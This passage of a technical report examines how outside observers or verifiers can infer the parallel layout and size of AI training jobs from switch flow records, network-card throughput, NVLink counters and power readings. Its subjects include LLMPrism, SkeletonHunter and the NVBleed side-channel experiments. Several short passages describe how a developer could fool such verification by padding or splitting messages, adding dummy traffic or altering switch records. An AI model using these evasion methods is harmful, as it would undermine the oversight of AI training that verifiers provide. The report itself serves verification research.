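Volume would distinguish the two less reliably. *MonkeyTree* (2026) gives data-parallel traffic as 7.5 times pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model. For Llama 3 405B, with its interleaved pipeline, the calculation in the previous section gave a ratio of only 2.2.

Timing could provide an independent check. *Understanding LLM Communication* (Borzyk, 2026) trained models on four GPUs with one kind of parallelism at a time. In the data-parallel run, communication came in bursts at the end of each step, with long pauses between them. In the pipeline run, GPUs sent and received data throughout the step. These measurements came from logs and profiles on the server, so they do not test whether switch records capture the same patterns.

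### Correcting the labels

The rule will mislabel some pairs. For example, it labels a data-parallel pair as a pipeline pair if the records happen to include flows of only one size. LLMPrism corrects labels by transitivity. If A shares a data-parallel group with B, and B shares it with C, then A and C must also be in the same group.

In the example, the accelerators numbered 1 in servers 1 to 4 form a data group, and a ring all-reduce links server 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1. If the link between servers 1 and 2 has the wrong label, the other three links still connect those servers' accelerators in the same data group, so the program can change the label to data-parallel.

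Transitivity can't correct a wrong label in a data group of two, because the group has only one link and no third member. In a larger group that uses a single ring, it can repair one wrong label but not two, because two missing links cut the ring into separate pieces. It also can't correct a pipeline link mislabeled as data-parallel. That label would join two data groups from different stages, and transitivity would then spread the error to other pairs.

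### Group sizes in the 64-accelerator job

With correct labels, the group sizes can be found by counting. Each of the eight clusters contains four pipeline pairs and two data-parallel rings of four links each, so the whole job has 32 pipeline pairs and 64 data-parallel pairs.

Connecting the data-parallel pairs gives 16 groups of four accelerators, so data parallelism is 4. Following the pipeline pairs from one accelerator to the next gives chains of two, so pipeline parallelism is 2.

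Tensor parallelism requires one more step, which is an inference from LLMPrism's output, since the program has no label for it. The three sizes must multiply to 64, so:

tensor parallelism = 64 / (4 × 2) = 8.

The switches carried none of the tensor-parallel traffic, but dividing the job's total number of accelerators by the two group sizes that the records reveal gives a tensor-parallel group size of 8. This matches the number of accelerators in a server, which supports the result. However, 8 is the product of the sizes of every kind of parallelism that stays inside a server, so it is the tensor-parallel group size only if no other kind stays inside.

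The model's size can be estimated without this deduction. The job runs four copies of the model on 64 accelerators, so each copy uses 16. Each accelerator sends 7.3 GB of data-parallel traffic per step, according to the ring formula. Dividing by 1.5, the factor for a ring of four, gives 4.9 GB of gradients. At two bytes per gradient, that is 2.4 billion parameters per accelerator, or 39 billion for the whole model, which is correct.

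### Rebuilding the timeline

LLMPrism uses the labels to reconstruct a timeline of each accelerator's activity. The data-parallel exchange comes at the end of a step, so the time between consecutive exchanges is the length of a step. Within each step, the pipeline transfers show when micro-batches moved between stages.

The periods between transfers are harder to interpret because they contain both computation and tensor-parallel all-reduces, which switch records can't distinguish. A faulty NVLink connection could therefore look like a GPU that computes slowly.

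### Test results

Jiang and colleagues tested the stages separately:

| Task | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding jobs | One minute of records from 2,880 accelerators | 19 jobs recognised |
| Labelling pairs, without correction | One minute of records from five jobs of 1,024 accelerators each | 96.00% of pairs correct |
| Labelling pairs, with correction | Same | 100% of pairs correct |
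| Rebuilding timelines | Comparison with the true timeline | Error within 0.3% |

In one minute, a job with steps of about 6.2 seconds, as long as Llama 3 405B's, would complete only nine steps. An observer would not need to follow a job for days to learn how its developer had divided it.

The four-percentage-point correction matters because a single wrong label can join two data groups or split a pipeline chain. In the 64-accelerator example, a 4% error rate would mean about four wrong labels among 96 pairs. The resulting groups would differ in size, which an observer could often spot because a normal job has groups of equal size. The observer would still have to decide which labels to change.

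The perfect score is also a little surprising if each data group used only one ring. A job of 1,024 accelerators with tensor and pipeline parallelism of 8 each would have 64 rings of 16 links. With 4% of labels wrong at random, some rings would probably have two errors, which transitivity alone could not repair. The errors may not have been random, or the groups may have had extra links. Hu and colleagues report that when NCCL uses trees instead of rings, it runs two different trees over the same members, which is one source of extra links.

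A 0.3% error in the timeline would be about 19 milliseconds over a 6.2-second step. The timeline is accurate enough to measure the length of a step, but the error is slightly longer than the 15 milliseconds that one micro-batch takes to pass forward through one layer of Llama 3 405B.

### Configurations that two labels can misread

The correct labels were known for only five jobs in these tests, all of them Huawei's own. That is a small sample given how many ways developers can divide a model. Some common configurations would cause trouble for the rules described above.

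The 64-accelerator example is one of them. Its pipeline pairs also carry the exchange that synchronises the copies of the embedding table. Li and colleagues left this exchange out of their volume calculations because it was so small, but LLMPrism's rule counts distinct transfer sizes, not total bytes. Applied strictly, the rule would find more than one size on each pipeline pair and label all 32 pairs data-parallel. It would then treat each cluster of eight as a single data group and identify no pipeline.

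Not every model has this problem, because the synchronisation is necessary only when the input and output layers share a table, according to NVIDIA's *core.distributed.finalize_model_grads*, part of the documentation for its Megatron-Core training library. A program could also ignore sizes that occur only once per step, since a pipeline pair repeats its usual transfer for every micro-batch. The 100% score implies that Huawei's test jobs did not have the problem or that LLMPrism can handle it.

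The extra traffic can be substantial in small models. All-reduces made up 37% of the bytes in Borzyk's pipeline-only run, and Borzyk suggests they probably came from synchronising gradients for shared parameters.

A second problem arises when part of a data group is inside one server. In Li and colleagues' other run on 64 GPUs, pipeline, tensor and data parallelism were all 4. The default order in NVIDIA's *core.parallel_state* places tensor groups on consecutive accelerators, then data groups, then pipeline stages. This puts two members of each data group in one server and two in the next. The switches record only links between servers. If those links always connect the same pairs of cards, a data group of four looks like two groups of two. The observer would then calculate a tensor group of 64 / (2 × 4), or 8, twice the true size, and would think that each copy of the model occupied 32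 accelerators instead of 16.

Context parallelism causes a different error. Context groups take part in the data-parallel exchange of gradients, as in the long-sequence stage of the Llama run, and their own exchanges add other flow sizes. LLMPrism's rule would label all this traffic data-parallel. The estimate of model size would still be right, because it depends on how many accelerators hold the same parameters. But the observer would overestimate how many separate batches of text the job processes at once.

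The table shows what the rules give when applied strictly to four jobs on 64 accelerators. These are worked examples, not test results.

| Job | True sizes | Inferred sizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running example, if the input and output tables were separate | Tensor 8, pipeline 2, data 4 | Tensor 8, pipeline 2, data 4 |
| Running example, with a shared table | Tensor 8, pipeline 2, data 4 | Tensor 8, pipeline 1, data 8 |
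| Data groups partly inside servers, with separate tables | Tensor 4, pipeline 4, data 4 | Tensor 8, pipeline 4, data 2 |
| Context parallelism between servers, with separate tables | Tensor 8, pipeline 2, data 2, context 2 | Tensor 8, pipeline 2, data 4 |

LLMPrism's largest gap is that it has no label for expert parallelism, although mixture-of-experts models are now common among the largest models. Flows in an all-to-all vary in size depending on how tokens are routed, so the rule would label them data-parallel. Transitivity would then merge all the accelerators in the all-to-all into one data-parallel group. To support these models, LLMPrism would need at least a third label and a way to recognise the all-to-all, perhaps from how many others each accelerator communicates with.

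### Use by an outside verifier

LLMPrism needs to know the physical layout of the data centre to join clusters. Huawei already knew this layout, but a verifier might have to get it from the operator or check the cabling on site. An error in the layout could make one large job look like several small ones, which would be serious if the rule being checked limited the size of a job.

Nobody running these jobs was trying to mislead the program, either. A customer who wanted to hide the configuration could cut pipeline messages into unequal pieces, which would add few bytes and lead the rule to label those pairs data-parallel. Padding data-parallel messages to a single size would lead the rule to label those pairs pipeline-parallel. The padding would use more bandwidth, but there may be plenty to spare, since each network card in the Llama calculation needed only 0.55 seconds of a 6.2-second step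 to send its data.

Hiding the number of accelerators would be harder. Copies of a model that train together have to combine their gradients, and the resulting traffic connects them however the developer formats the messages. Splitting messages into unequal pieces or padding them would make the labels from LLMPrism's second stage unreliable, but would not affect the clusters from the first. The first stage is therefore more useful to a verifier when the prover controls the training software but not the switches. A prover that also runs the switches can alter the flow records. Some newer network designs change these records with no intent to deceive, for example by having switches add up gradients in transit.

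## Inferring parallel groups from throughput alone: Alibaba Cloud's SkeletonHunter

Alibaba Cloud uses the throughput of network cards, the amount of data each card sends or receives per second, to infer how customers have divided their training jobs. Throughput does not show where the data goes. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian et al., 2025) describes a system that takes one throughput reading per card per second and combines the readings with facts the provider already has: which cards belong to each job, which server each card is in, and how the network is wired.

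### Why Alibaba wanted the parallel groups

Alibaba's customers train models in containers, isolated software environments that the provider can start and remove quickly. Most containers have eight network cards, one for each GPU. SkeletonHunter finds faults by having the cards ping each other, sending a small test message and timing the reply.

The tests have to be fast, because a connection failure of more than four seconds can crash a whole job. In a job with 2,048 cards, pinging every pair took 34 minutes. Most of those pings were unnecessary, since most pairs never exchange training data, but Alibaba did not know which pairs did. Liu and colleagues ruled out modifying the communication software inside customers' containers to log connections, because of privacy, security and stability concerns. They could measure throughput without touching that software.

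### Few partners for each card

On a rail-optimised network, almost all traffic between servers stays within a rail. Pinging only between cards on the same rail removed about seven-eighths of the pairs and cut the test of 2,048 cards to four minutes.

Most pairs on the same rail don't exchange data either. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 512-accelerator job with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism all set to 8. Each card's list has 64 same-rail destinations, but only nine are active. Nine fits the seven other members of the card's data-parallel group plus its two pipeline neighbours. Testing only the active pairs cut the time for 2,048 cards to 25 seconds.

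In the 64-accelerator example, 224 pairs of accelerators are on the same rail, and 128 of those pairs share a data or pipeline group. To find those 128 pairs, the provider has to work out the groups.

### One large burst per step

Throughput rises sharply when the data groups combine their gradients at the end of a step. Liu and colleagues show 15 minutes of readings from four cards in one container, with regular peaks of up to 15 gigabits per second and little traffic in between. Each reading is an average over one second, and they say the true peaks were close to the card's full speed. At 200 gigabits per second, the slower of the two speeds in Alibaba's cluster, a card could send 15 gigabits in less than a tenth of a second.

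The averaging is just as strong in the 64-accelerator example. Each accelerator sends 7.3 GB of data-parallel traffic per step, which takes about 0.15 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. A one-second reading would show this as 58 gigabits per second, or as two lower values if the burst spanned two readings.

Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, found similar regularity on a Princeton University cluster, which they monitored every 100 milliseconds. One job, probably AI training, used 16 GPUs in four servers. Its traffic repeated every seven seconds for 12 hours, about 6,000 times, with almost no noise. However, this is only one job, and their ten days of data included just seven jobs that used more than one server. They also found periodic NVLink traffic in a neuroscience job and a psychology job, so regular bursts alone don't identify large-scale language-model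 training.

The regularity may arise partly because a training job uses few kinds of exchange. *NIXT* (2026) logged collective operations inside the NCCL library during training on up to 2,048 H100s and found that a small number of group layouts and message sizes accounted for most of the traffic.

### From throughput to group sizes

SkeletonHunter first converts each card's readings into a spectrum with a short-time Fourier transform. A Fourier transform represents a series of measurements as a sum of regular oscillations and gives the strength of each frequency. The short-time version does this for one stretch of time, or window, after another. If x(n) is the throughput in second n, and w is a weighting function that is zero outside the window, the strength of frequency f around time t is

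|X(t, f)| = | Σₙ x(n) · w(n − t) · e^(−2πifn) |.

Liu and colleagues say a typical step lasts about 30 seconds. A burst every 30 seconds produces a peak at 1/30 (about 0.033) hertz and further peaks at multiples of that frequency. Readings taken once a second can't represent frequencies above 0.5 hertz, so steps need to last at least two seconds to be measured this way.

The program then groups cards with similar spectra. Copies of the model do the same work on different text, so cards that hold the same part of the model should send data in the same rhythm. The method is hierarchical clustering, which builds groups according to how similar their members are, with three additional conditions:

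- Groups should be as equal in size as possible. With k groups of sizes c₁ to cₖ and average size c̄, the program minimises the variance, (1/k) Σ (cᵢ − c̄)².
- The average size, rounded to a whole number, must divide the number of cards in the job.
- No group may contain two cards from the same server.

The rounded average is the inferred data-parallel size. Dividing the number of cards by this size gives the product of the tensor-parallel and pipeline-parallel sizes. To separate these two, the program compares when the bursts occur, because different pipeline stages send their data at slightly different times.

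In the 64-accelerator example, servers 1 to 4 hold the first half of the model and servers 5 to 8 the second. Suppose the two halves have distinguishable spectra. The 32 cards in servers 1 to 4 would all look alike, because members of a tensor group send equal amounts at the same times. The ban on two cards from one server limits each group to four cards, and the wiring shows which four are on the same rail. The 32 cards therefore form eight groups of four. Servers 5 to 8 produce another eight groups, so data parallelism is 4 and

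tensor × pipeline = 64 / 4 = 16.

Eight of the 16 groups burst at one time and the other eight at another. That means there are two pipeline stages, which leaves a tensor-parallel size of 8. All three sizes are correct, although the readings contain no destinations or NVLink traffic.

### Telling pipeline stages apart

This example's weak point is its assumption that the two pipeline stages have different spectra. Both stages hold nearly the same number of parameters and exchange equal amounts of pipeline traffic, so their throughput differs mainly by a short delay. Delaying a repeating signal does not change the strength of its frequencies, so the two stages will look almost the same if the window covers several steps. The program could then form groups of eight, with one card from every server, and infer data parallelism of 8 and no pipeline.

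A window shorter than a step could capture the delay, but only if the delay is long enough to affect one-second readings. In a 30-second step with eight stages and 32 micro-batches, each stage of an ordinary pipeline would spend about 0.8 seconds on a micro-batch, including 0.5 seconds on the backward pass. Neighbouring stages would finish their last backward passes half a second apart, and the first and last stages 3.6 seconds apart. The program would have a reasonable chance of separating at least some of these stages.

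Llama 3 405B would be much harder. Its interleaved pipeline has delays of about 30 milliseconds between neighbouring stages, so all 16 stages would finish within half a second of each other. An observer could look for small, consistent differences over many steps, but this would require closely synchronised clocks on all the servers.

The order of the stages can also be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues say that a burst always reaches the first stage before the second. But in the usual pipeline schedule that Li and colleagues describe, the first stage finishes its backward passes last. If each stage combines its gradients as soon as it is ready, the bursts at the end of the step come in reverse order. An observer could still count the stages correctly but could number them backwards.

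### How much comes from prior knowledge

SkeletonHunter starts with a list of the accelerators in each job, which LLMPrism has to find. The number of accelerators and the three conditions rule out most configurations, so SkeletonHunter needs throughput data only to choose among the rest. For 64 accelerators in eight servers, a data-parallel group can only have one, two, four or eight members. If the tensor-parallel size is also one of these numbers, 16 configurations remain. For 512 accelerators in 64 servers, the same reasoning leaves 28.

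The list is short partly because customers favour certain job sizes. Liu and colleagues note that the number of GPUs is usually one of a few values, such as 128, 512 or 1,024, and often a multiple of eight. Other sizes leave more possibilities: a job with 720 GPUs in 90 servers, a size that also appears in Alibaba's data, could have any of 24 data-group sizes, compared with seven for 512 GPUs.

Rounding the average group size, which is the number of cards divided by the number of groups, also helps correct clustering mistakes. In the 64-card job, any number of groups from 15 to 18 gives an average that rounds to 4. With 14 groups the average rounds to 5, which the program rejects because 5 does not divide 64. But the conditions can't determine the size by themselves, because equal groups of one, two, four or eight cards all satisfy them perfectly. The program has to use the spectra to choose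 among these sizes.

An outside verifier might not have a trustworthy list of the cards in each job. Cards in the same job share a step length, so the verifier could start to build a list by grouping cards whose spectra have the same main frequency. This would be less reliable than following connections in flow records, because two separate jobs can have steps of the same length.

### What the production results measure

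SkeletonHunter monitors more than 40,000 network cards and about 2,000 jobs at a time. Liu and colleagues evaluated it with data from March to August 2024 from a cluster of more than 4,000 servers. It found 4,816 network failures, with a precision of 98.2% (the share of reported failures that were real) and a recall of 99.3% (the share of real failures that it reported). The researchers learned of missed failures from customers, so the recall figure doesn't account for any that customers didn't notice.

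These figures measure fault detection. The evaluation also covers the number of pings, the time they take and the load on the servers, but it doesn't compare inferred group sizes with true ones. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison for LLMPrism, though only on five jobs.

High recall is weak evidence that SkeletonHunter infers the groups correctly, because it could get some groups wrong and still detect nearly all the faults. Many of the faults it found were in network cards, switches or servers, and such faults can affect several connections at once. For example, a ping between two cards that never exchange training data could still reveal that one of them is broken.

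Outsiders can't easily run the missing test. The SkeletonHunter project page lists the code as under internal review, and the sample data it provides contains ping results rather than throughput readings.

When SkeletonHunter infers a group incorrectly, Alibaba often only sends some unnecessary pings. A verifier who used the same method to estimate the number of model copies could reach a false conclusion about the model's size.

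### Unusual layouts

The conditions that help with ordinary jobs can force an unusual job into the wrong pattern. The table applies them to four worked examples, each with 64 accelerators in eight servers. These are not test results, and they assume that the program makes the largest groups the conditions allow whenever cards have matching spectra.

| Job | True sizes | Inferred sizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
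| Running example, with distinguishable stages | Tensor 8, pipeline 2, data 4 | Tensor 8, pipeline 2, data 4 |
| Running example, with indistinguishable stages | Tensor 8, pipeline 2, data 4 | Tensor 8, pipeline 1, data 8 |
| Data groups partly inside servers, with distinguishable stages | Tensor 4, pipeline 4, data 4 | Tensor 8, pipeline 4, data 2 |
| Data parallelism only | Tensor 1, pipeline 1, data 64 | Tensor 8, pipeline 1, data 8 |

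In the third case, the ban on grouping two cards from the same server splits each data group in half, causing the same error as LLMPrism's rules. In the last case, all 64 cards belong to one data group, but the ban limits groups to eight cards. The program would then attribute the remaining factor of 8 to tensor parallelism, which the job doesn't use.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the inference may fail when customers are debugging software or using new kinds of parallelism. They propose checking whether the inferred connections still match the observed bursts. They also expect the method to work for expert parallelism, but don't report testing it.

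A customer who wanted to hide the configuration could fill the quiet periods with dummy traffic. If every card sent data at a constant rate, the throughput readings would contain no bursts to compare. Flow records would still show which cards exchanged data, although dummy transfers to unrelated cards could make those records misleading too.

### How closely the steps repeat

Other jobs can disturb the rhythm without anyone intending it. *LEVELLER* (Li, Li and colleagues, China Telecom and Temple University, 2026) reports that competition for network links affected more than 36% of training jobs in data from Alibaba. In one example, three jobs would each take three units of time per step on an empty network, but when they share a link equally, their steps take 6, 6 and 4.5 units on average. The main frequency in a job's spectrum therefore depends partly on the jobs sharing its links. The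 number of bytes per step is a more stable basis for comparing steps because this competition doesn't change it.

Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPulse*, use this stability to detect faults that switches fail to report. Their system is for networks that spread the packets of each transfer across all the spine switches. If one server sends d bytes to another, and faults block f of the s spine switches for that pair, each remaining spine switch should carry

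d / (s − f)

bytes. With 16 working spine switches, each carries one-sixteenth of the data. If one becomes unavailable, each of the others carries one-fifteenth, an increase of 6.7%. The switch at the receiving end adds up the predictions for all senders and compares them with the number of bytes that arrive at each port during an all-reduce. It can also use measurements from the first few steps as the prediction, without knowing the job's configuration.

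Krebs and colleagues tested this in a simulated network with 32 leaf switches, which connect to the servers, and 16 spine switches. An alarm threshold of 1% caught every fault that made a link lose at least 1.5% of its packets, with no false alarms. The threshold allows for small random differences in how the switches spread the packets. Adding up the traffic on all the ports would remove most of this randomness, so the total should vary even less from step to step.

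An observer could use the same comparison to notice when a job changes size or layout. But the test covered only a ring all-reduce with one server per leaf switch, not a real training job. The switches also need a way to identify which packets to count, so Krebs and colleagues propose a modified communication library that tags the packets of one all-reduce per step. A developer who controls the library could change the tags, so a verifier would need another way to identify the all-reduce. Mixture-of-experts models would be harder to monitor, because the switches would need new predictions for their all-to-all exchanges at every step.

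## What NVLink counters and delays reveal: the NVBleed experiments

About 90% of the bytes in the Llama 3 405B calculation were tensor-parallel traffic, which stays on NVLink and never reaches the switches or network cards that LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter measure. Most evidence about NVLink traffic itself comes from security researchers, who worry that one user of a shared machine could spy on another. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found two sources of information about another program's NVLink traffic: counters that total everyone's bytes on a shared link, and delays when two programs use the link at once.

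The NVBleed experiments used two machines with eight GPUs each, an Nvidia DGX-1 with P100s and a Google Cloud machine with V100s. In both, NVLink cables connect GPUs directly. Each P100 has four links, one to each of four neighbours, and each V100 has six, three to each of two neighbours.

### Shared counters and delays

Nvidia's GPUs count NVLink traffic to help programmers tune their software. Zhang and colleagues examined 14 of these counters and found that some count only the traffic of the program that reads them, while others count the traffic of every program on the link. When they ran the 3D-rendering program Blender alongside a steady data transfer of their own, the shared counters showed a separate burst for each of the five frames Blender drew. The counters also distinguish data sent from data received, and can report each link separately.

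Delays reveal the same activity less directly. If a program repeatedly copies a small block of data between two GPUs, each copy takes longer while another program is using the link. Four bytes of competing traffic could add more than 10% to the copying time, and the delays became consistent above 256 bytes, the size of the largest NVLink packet. The P100s were more sensitive to competing traffic than the V100s because only one link connects each pair of P100s.

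*Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used only delays. It found that a copy between two V100s took about 28,000 processor clock cycles on an idle link and 68,000 while another program was moving data. The researchers also plotted the delays caused by four molecular-dynamics programs. The four curves looked clearly different, but the researchers did not yet test whether software could tell the curves apart.

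Delays also transmit information faster than counters. *NVBleed* measured this by having one program send a message to another through each signal. Delays carried up to 70.6 kilobits per second and counters only 1.9, mainly because Nvidia's profiling software takes time to return each reading. Even the slower rate implies roughly two counter readings per millisecond. The Llama run performs a tensor-parallel all-reduce about every 11 milliseconds on average, so counters read this quickly could in principle separate one all-reduce from the next.

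NVLink can also leak information about how a program uses memory. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) measured delays in a P100's cache, a small, fast memory that neighbouring GPUs can reach over NVLink. From these delays they could identify the program running on the other GPU and, in a simple case, the number of neurons in one layer of a neural network.

### Recognising 18 programs

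Zhang and colleagues tested whether NVLink measurements could identify which of 18 programs was running. Eight were molecular-dynamics benchmarks, and the other ten trained neural networks with data parallelism, from a simple regression model to image classifiers such as VGG16 and ResNet-50. They recorded each program 50 times on two, four and eight GPUs and summarised the recordings with statistics such as the mean and the range. They then trained standard classification software on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

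The table gives the best F1 score for each setup. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, and 100% is perfect. Random guessing would identify about one program in 18, or 5.6%.

| GPUs in use | Machine | Delays alone | Delays and counters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | P100 | 82.69% | 92.22% |
| 2 | V100 | 96.77% | 97.78% |
| 4 | P100 | 88.04% | 95.43% |
| 4 | V100 | 89.17% | 88.60% |
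| 8 | P100 | 82.27% | 90.91% |
| 8 | V100 | 73.41% | 85.40% |

The counters contributed little to the highest score, 97.78%. The recall figures imply that adding them raised the number of correct answers from 174 to 176 out of 180 test recordings. Counters helped much more on eight V100s, where the number rose from 133 to 155, but made no real difference on four V100s.

Scores were lowest with eight GPUs in most cases, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the more complex wiring. The decline wasn't steady on the P100 machine, which scored higher with four GPUs than with two. The choice of classification method mattered more than either factor. The two better methods produced all the scores in the table, while a simpler one scored between 22% and 67%.

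These scores measure how well the software recognized programs from a known list. It was trained on recordings of every program in the test, and it would have assigned one of the same 18 names to a program it had never encountered. It also didn't have to recover any layout, because all ten neural networks used data parallelism and the researchers scored each number of GPUs separately. The results therefore don't show whether an observer could tell data parallelism from tensor parallelism, or two GPUs from eight.

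Differences in size between the networks may have made them easier to tell apart. VGG16 has more than 130 million parameters and ResNet-18 about 11 million, so VGG16 exchanges roughly 12 times as much gradient data per step. A classifier could separate the two by volume without learning anything about their layers, and Zhang and colleagues left recovering layer settings to future work. All ten networks are tiny by current standards, and none is a large language model. They trained on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits.

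### Newer hardware

The experiments did not cover NVSwitch, which now connects the GPUs in most large training servers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the V100's total NVLink bandwidth as 300 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100 and 1,800 for the B200. It also says NVSwitch lets every pair of GPUs in an H100 server communicate at full speed at the same time. Programs on separate pairs of GPUs should therefore delay each other less than on the older machines, but *NVBleed* did not measure this.

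Measuring delays is also difficult because it requires a second program on the same links, and a large training job usually uses every GPU in its servers. Another cloud customer would then have no GPU from which to observe the job. A verifier could ask to run a measuring program on those servers, but the program would compete with the training for bandwidth.

Other leaks exist on recent hardware. *PAGE404* (2026) studied Nvidia's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU with a version of NVLink. Delays in moving memory between the two could be observed across the partitions that are supposed to isolate users of one GPU. The paper used these delays to distinguish workloads, including language models, with about 90% accuracy, and to estimate the number of tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory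 Subsystem* (2026) found a leak through the server's main memory between two GPUs without NVLink. Neither paper shows that an observer could recover how a training job is divided.

### Leakage between virtual machines

Cloud providers often divide a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and should keep their users' activity private. Zhang and colleagues rented a Google Cloud machine with four V100 GPUs and created two virtual machines inside it, each with two of them. An NVLink connection ran between the two pairs, but neither virtual machine used it.

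When Blender ran in the first virtual machine, a counter on a GPU in the second rose and fell with Blender's traffic. The counter showed only part of the volume, but the pattern was consistent enough to identify which of 50 animated characters Blender was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.57%. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Within a single virtual machine, the same test scored 91.56% with delays and counters and 86.86% with delays alone.

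Traffic between two GPUs can affect the counter on a link that doesn't carry it, and the NVBleed paper doesn't explain how. A verifier therefore can't assume that a nonzero reading means data crossed that link.

The experiment is weaker evidence about real cloud customers. The team controlled both virtual machines and their host machine, and assumed an attacker could get a place on the same server as the target. They tested only Blender, not neural networks, across the boundary between virtual machines.

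### Proposed defences

Zhang and colleagues considered slowing down or blocking access to the counters. When they limited readings to one per second, the F1 score for recognising Blender characters was still above 40%. Blocking the counters completely didn't stop the leak either, because they could estimate the traffic from delays and still score over 83%.

Another option is to deny ordinary programs access to precise clocks, which would make delays harder to measure. But legitimate programs need those clocks, and an attacker could build a substitute. The paper's third proposal is to look for programs that monitor NVLink unusually often or keep creating competition for it. An existing system of this kind protects only a single GPU, and it works partly by dividing up shared hardware, which NVLink does not support.

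### Which counters Nvidia exposes, and to whom

Since version 418.43, Nvidia's Linux drivers have by default blocked ordinary users from reading the profiling counters that *NVBleed* relied on, according to the company's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*. Nvidia made the change in response to a 2018 paper on spying through GPU counters. Both machines in the *NVBleed* experiments had newer drivers, so an administrator had presumably allowed access to the counters. Zhang and colleagues point out that major cloud providers let customers choose their own driver, which weakens any restriction that depends on the driver version.

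Administrators can still read the counters and give others access. From driver version R610, they can grant access to individual users or groups, who can profile only the GPUs they already have permission to use. *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a support page from the cloud provider Crusoe, shows the restriction in force on an H100 and explains how an administrator can lift it.

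NVIDIA's management library, which monitoring tools use, provides other readings. NVIDIA now lists a sending and a receiving rate for each of up to 36 links, and the bytes on individual links since the last reboot. NVIDIA's *Field Value Enums* adds total bytes and packets for fifth-generation NVLink, the version in the B200, and throughput with and without protocol overhead. Neither list specifies which users may read these values.

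Nvidia also sells or supplies tools that collect such readings across a whole cluster:

- NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* describes how its Run:ai software can show NVLink transfer rates for each GPU, server and job.
- NVIDIA's *data collection rationale* explains that its Fleet Intelligence service collects the total NVLink bytes sent and received by each GPU on enrolled machines, partly to find imbalances in communication.

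A cluster operator can therefore get NVLink totals without the techniques in *NVBleed*, but an outside verifier would still depend on the prover's software for those totals.

### Estimating the size of a tensor group

Neither *NVBleed* nor its predecessor used NVLink measurements to work out how a job was divided. Byte counts could reveal the size of the tensor group, but this is an inference from the volume formulas for Llama, not an experimental result.

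How much the per-link counts reveal depends partly on the wiring. In one of the clusters that Li and colleagues used, each server had four V100s, with two links between every pair. If a job there used tensor groups of two, and no other traffic stayed inside the server, only two of the six pairs would exchange data, so the per-link counts would show which GPUs were in each group. In the same researchers' Hopper servers, every link runs to one of four NVSwitches, so per-link counts can't identify the groups this way.

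The total for each GPU is still useful when an observer combines it with data from the scale-out network. By the volume formulas, each member of a tensor group of size t sends 2(t − 1)/t times the activation block per all-reduce and, if it sends only its own slice, 1/t of the block per pipeline transfer. Dividing the first by the second removes the unknown size of the block:

bytes per all-reduce / bytes per pipeline transfer = 2(t − 1).

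For Llama, 470 MB divided by 33.6 MB is 14, so the group size t is 8. A group of four would give a ratio of 6, and a group of two would give 2. These ratios are far enough apart that packet headers in the NVLink count would not make one group size look like another. Pipeline transfers alone could not distinguish these group sizes.

An observer who has only per-step traffic totals can still narrow down the size of the tensor-parallel group. Llama's accelerators send 240.5 GB of tensor traffic and 8.6 GB of pipeline traffic per step, a ratio of 28. With four all-reduces per layer, the formulas make this ratio equal to 4(t − 1) times the number of layers in each pipeline chunk, where t is the group size. The group could have eight members with one layer per chunk, which is correct, or two members with seven layers per chunk. It could not have four, because that would require a fractional number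 of layers.

These calculations assume that the communication library uses rings and that the accelerators do the adding themselves. If each accelerator sent the whole activation block through the pipeline, the first ratio would be 1.75 for a group of eight and 1.5 for a group of four. The observer would then need more accurate counts, preferably without protocol overhead.

NVLink readings within a step would also help show whether a job uses tensor parallelism at all. In the worked example of 64 accelerators with only data parallelism, SkeletonHunter's conditions lead to a false tensor group of eight. But data-parallel traffic on NVLink would be concentrated around the gradient exchange, while tensor-parallel traffic would continue through every layer of every micro-batch.

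### Combining network and power measurements

*DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels* (Dai, Guo and Wang, 2024) combines network traffic with a machine's power use during training to reconstruct the architecture of neural networks. It reports over 90% accuracy for hyperparameters, the settings that define each layer. Unlike the *NVBleed* tests, its tests did not require the model to be on a known list.

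The researchers' training software, MXNet, sent gradients to a central machine called a parameter server, which returned updated parameters. For the first two steps, MXNet sent each layer's data separately, with a run of empty packets between layers, so the researchers could count the layers and add up the bytes in each. They also separated each layer's weights from its biases, the numbers that the layer adds to its results. In a fully connected layer, the number of biases equals the number of neurons.

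In a convolutional layer, which passes small filters over an image, the number of biases equals the number of filters. The size of the filters then follows from the number of weights:

weights = filters in the previous layer × filters in this layer × filter width × filter height.

Power readings from the computer's processor and memory, taken every 50 microseconds, showed when each layer's computation began and ended. They also helped identify the layer's type, because a convolutional layer needs far more computation than a fully connected layer with the same number of parameters. The classification software identified layer types with 99.8% accuracy on five models that were not in its training data.

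The reconstructions were close but not exact. For the image classifier AlexNet, the method found the correct number of filters in all five convolutional layers but the correct filter width in only three. It gave the final layer 121 outputs instead of 100. The average error was about 70% for the smallest blocks of parameters, compared with 1.5% for the size range that contained most of the blocks.

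Dai and colleagues ran these tests on three desktop computers without GPUs, connected at one gigabit per second. They assumed that an attacker could observe the network and read power data from the same machine as the target. When they also ran a database on that machine, the errors grew, but the method still located most layers accurately. The method works only for models whose layers form a simple chain, which excludes modern language models because they have extra connections between layers.

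Even if a large language model's software merges the gradients of several layers into one message, an observer might still be able to count the layers from power readings.

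## What all-to-all traffic reveals about mixture-of-experts models

Unlike the traffic of a dense model, the all-to-all exchanges of a mixture-of-experts model depend on the text the model is processing. An observer who measures them can therefore learn about the text as well as the configuration.

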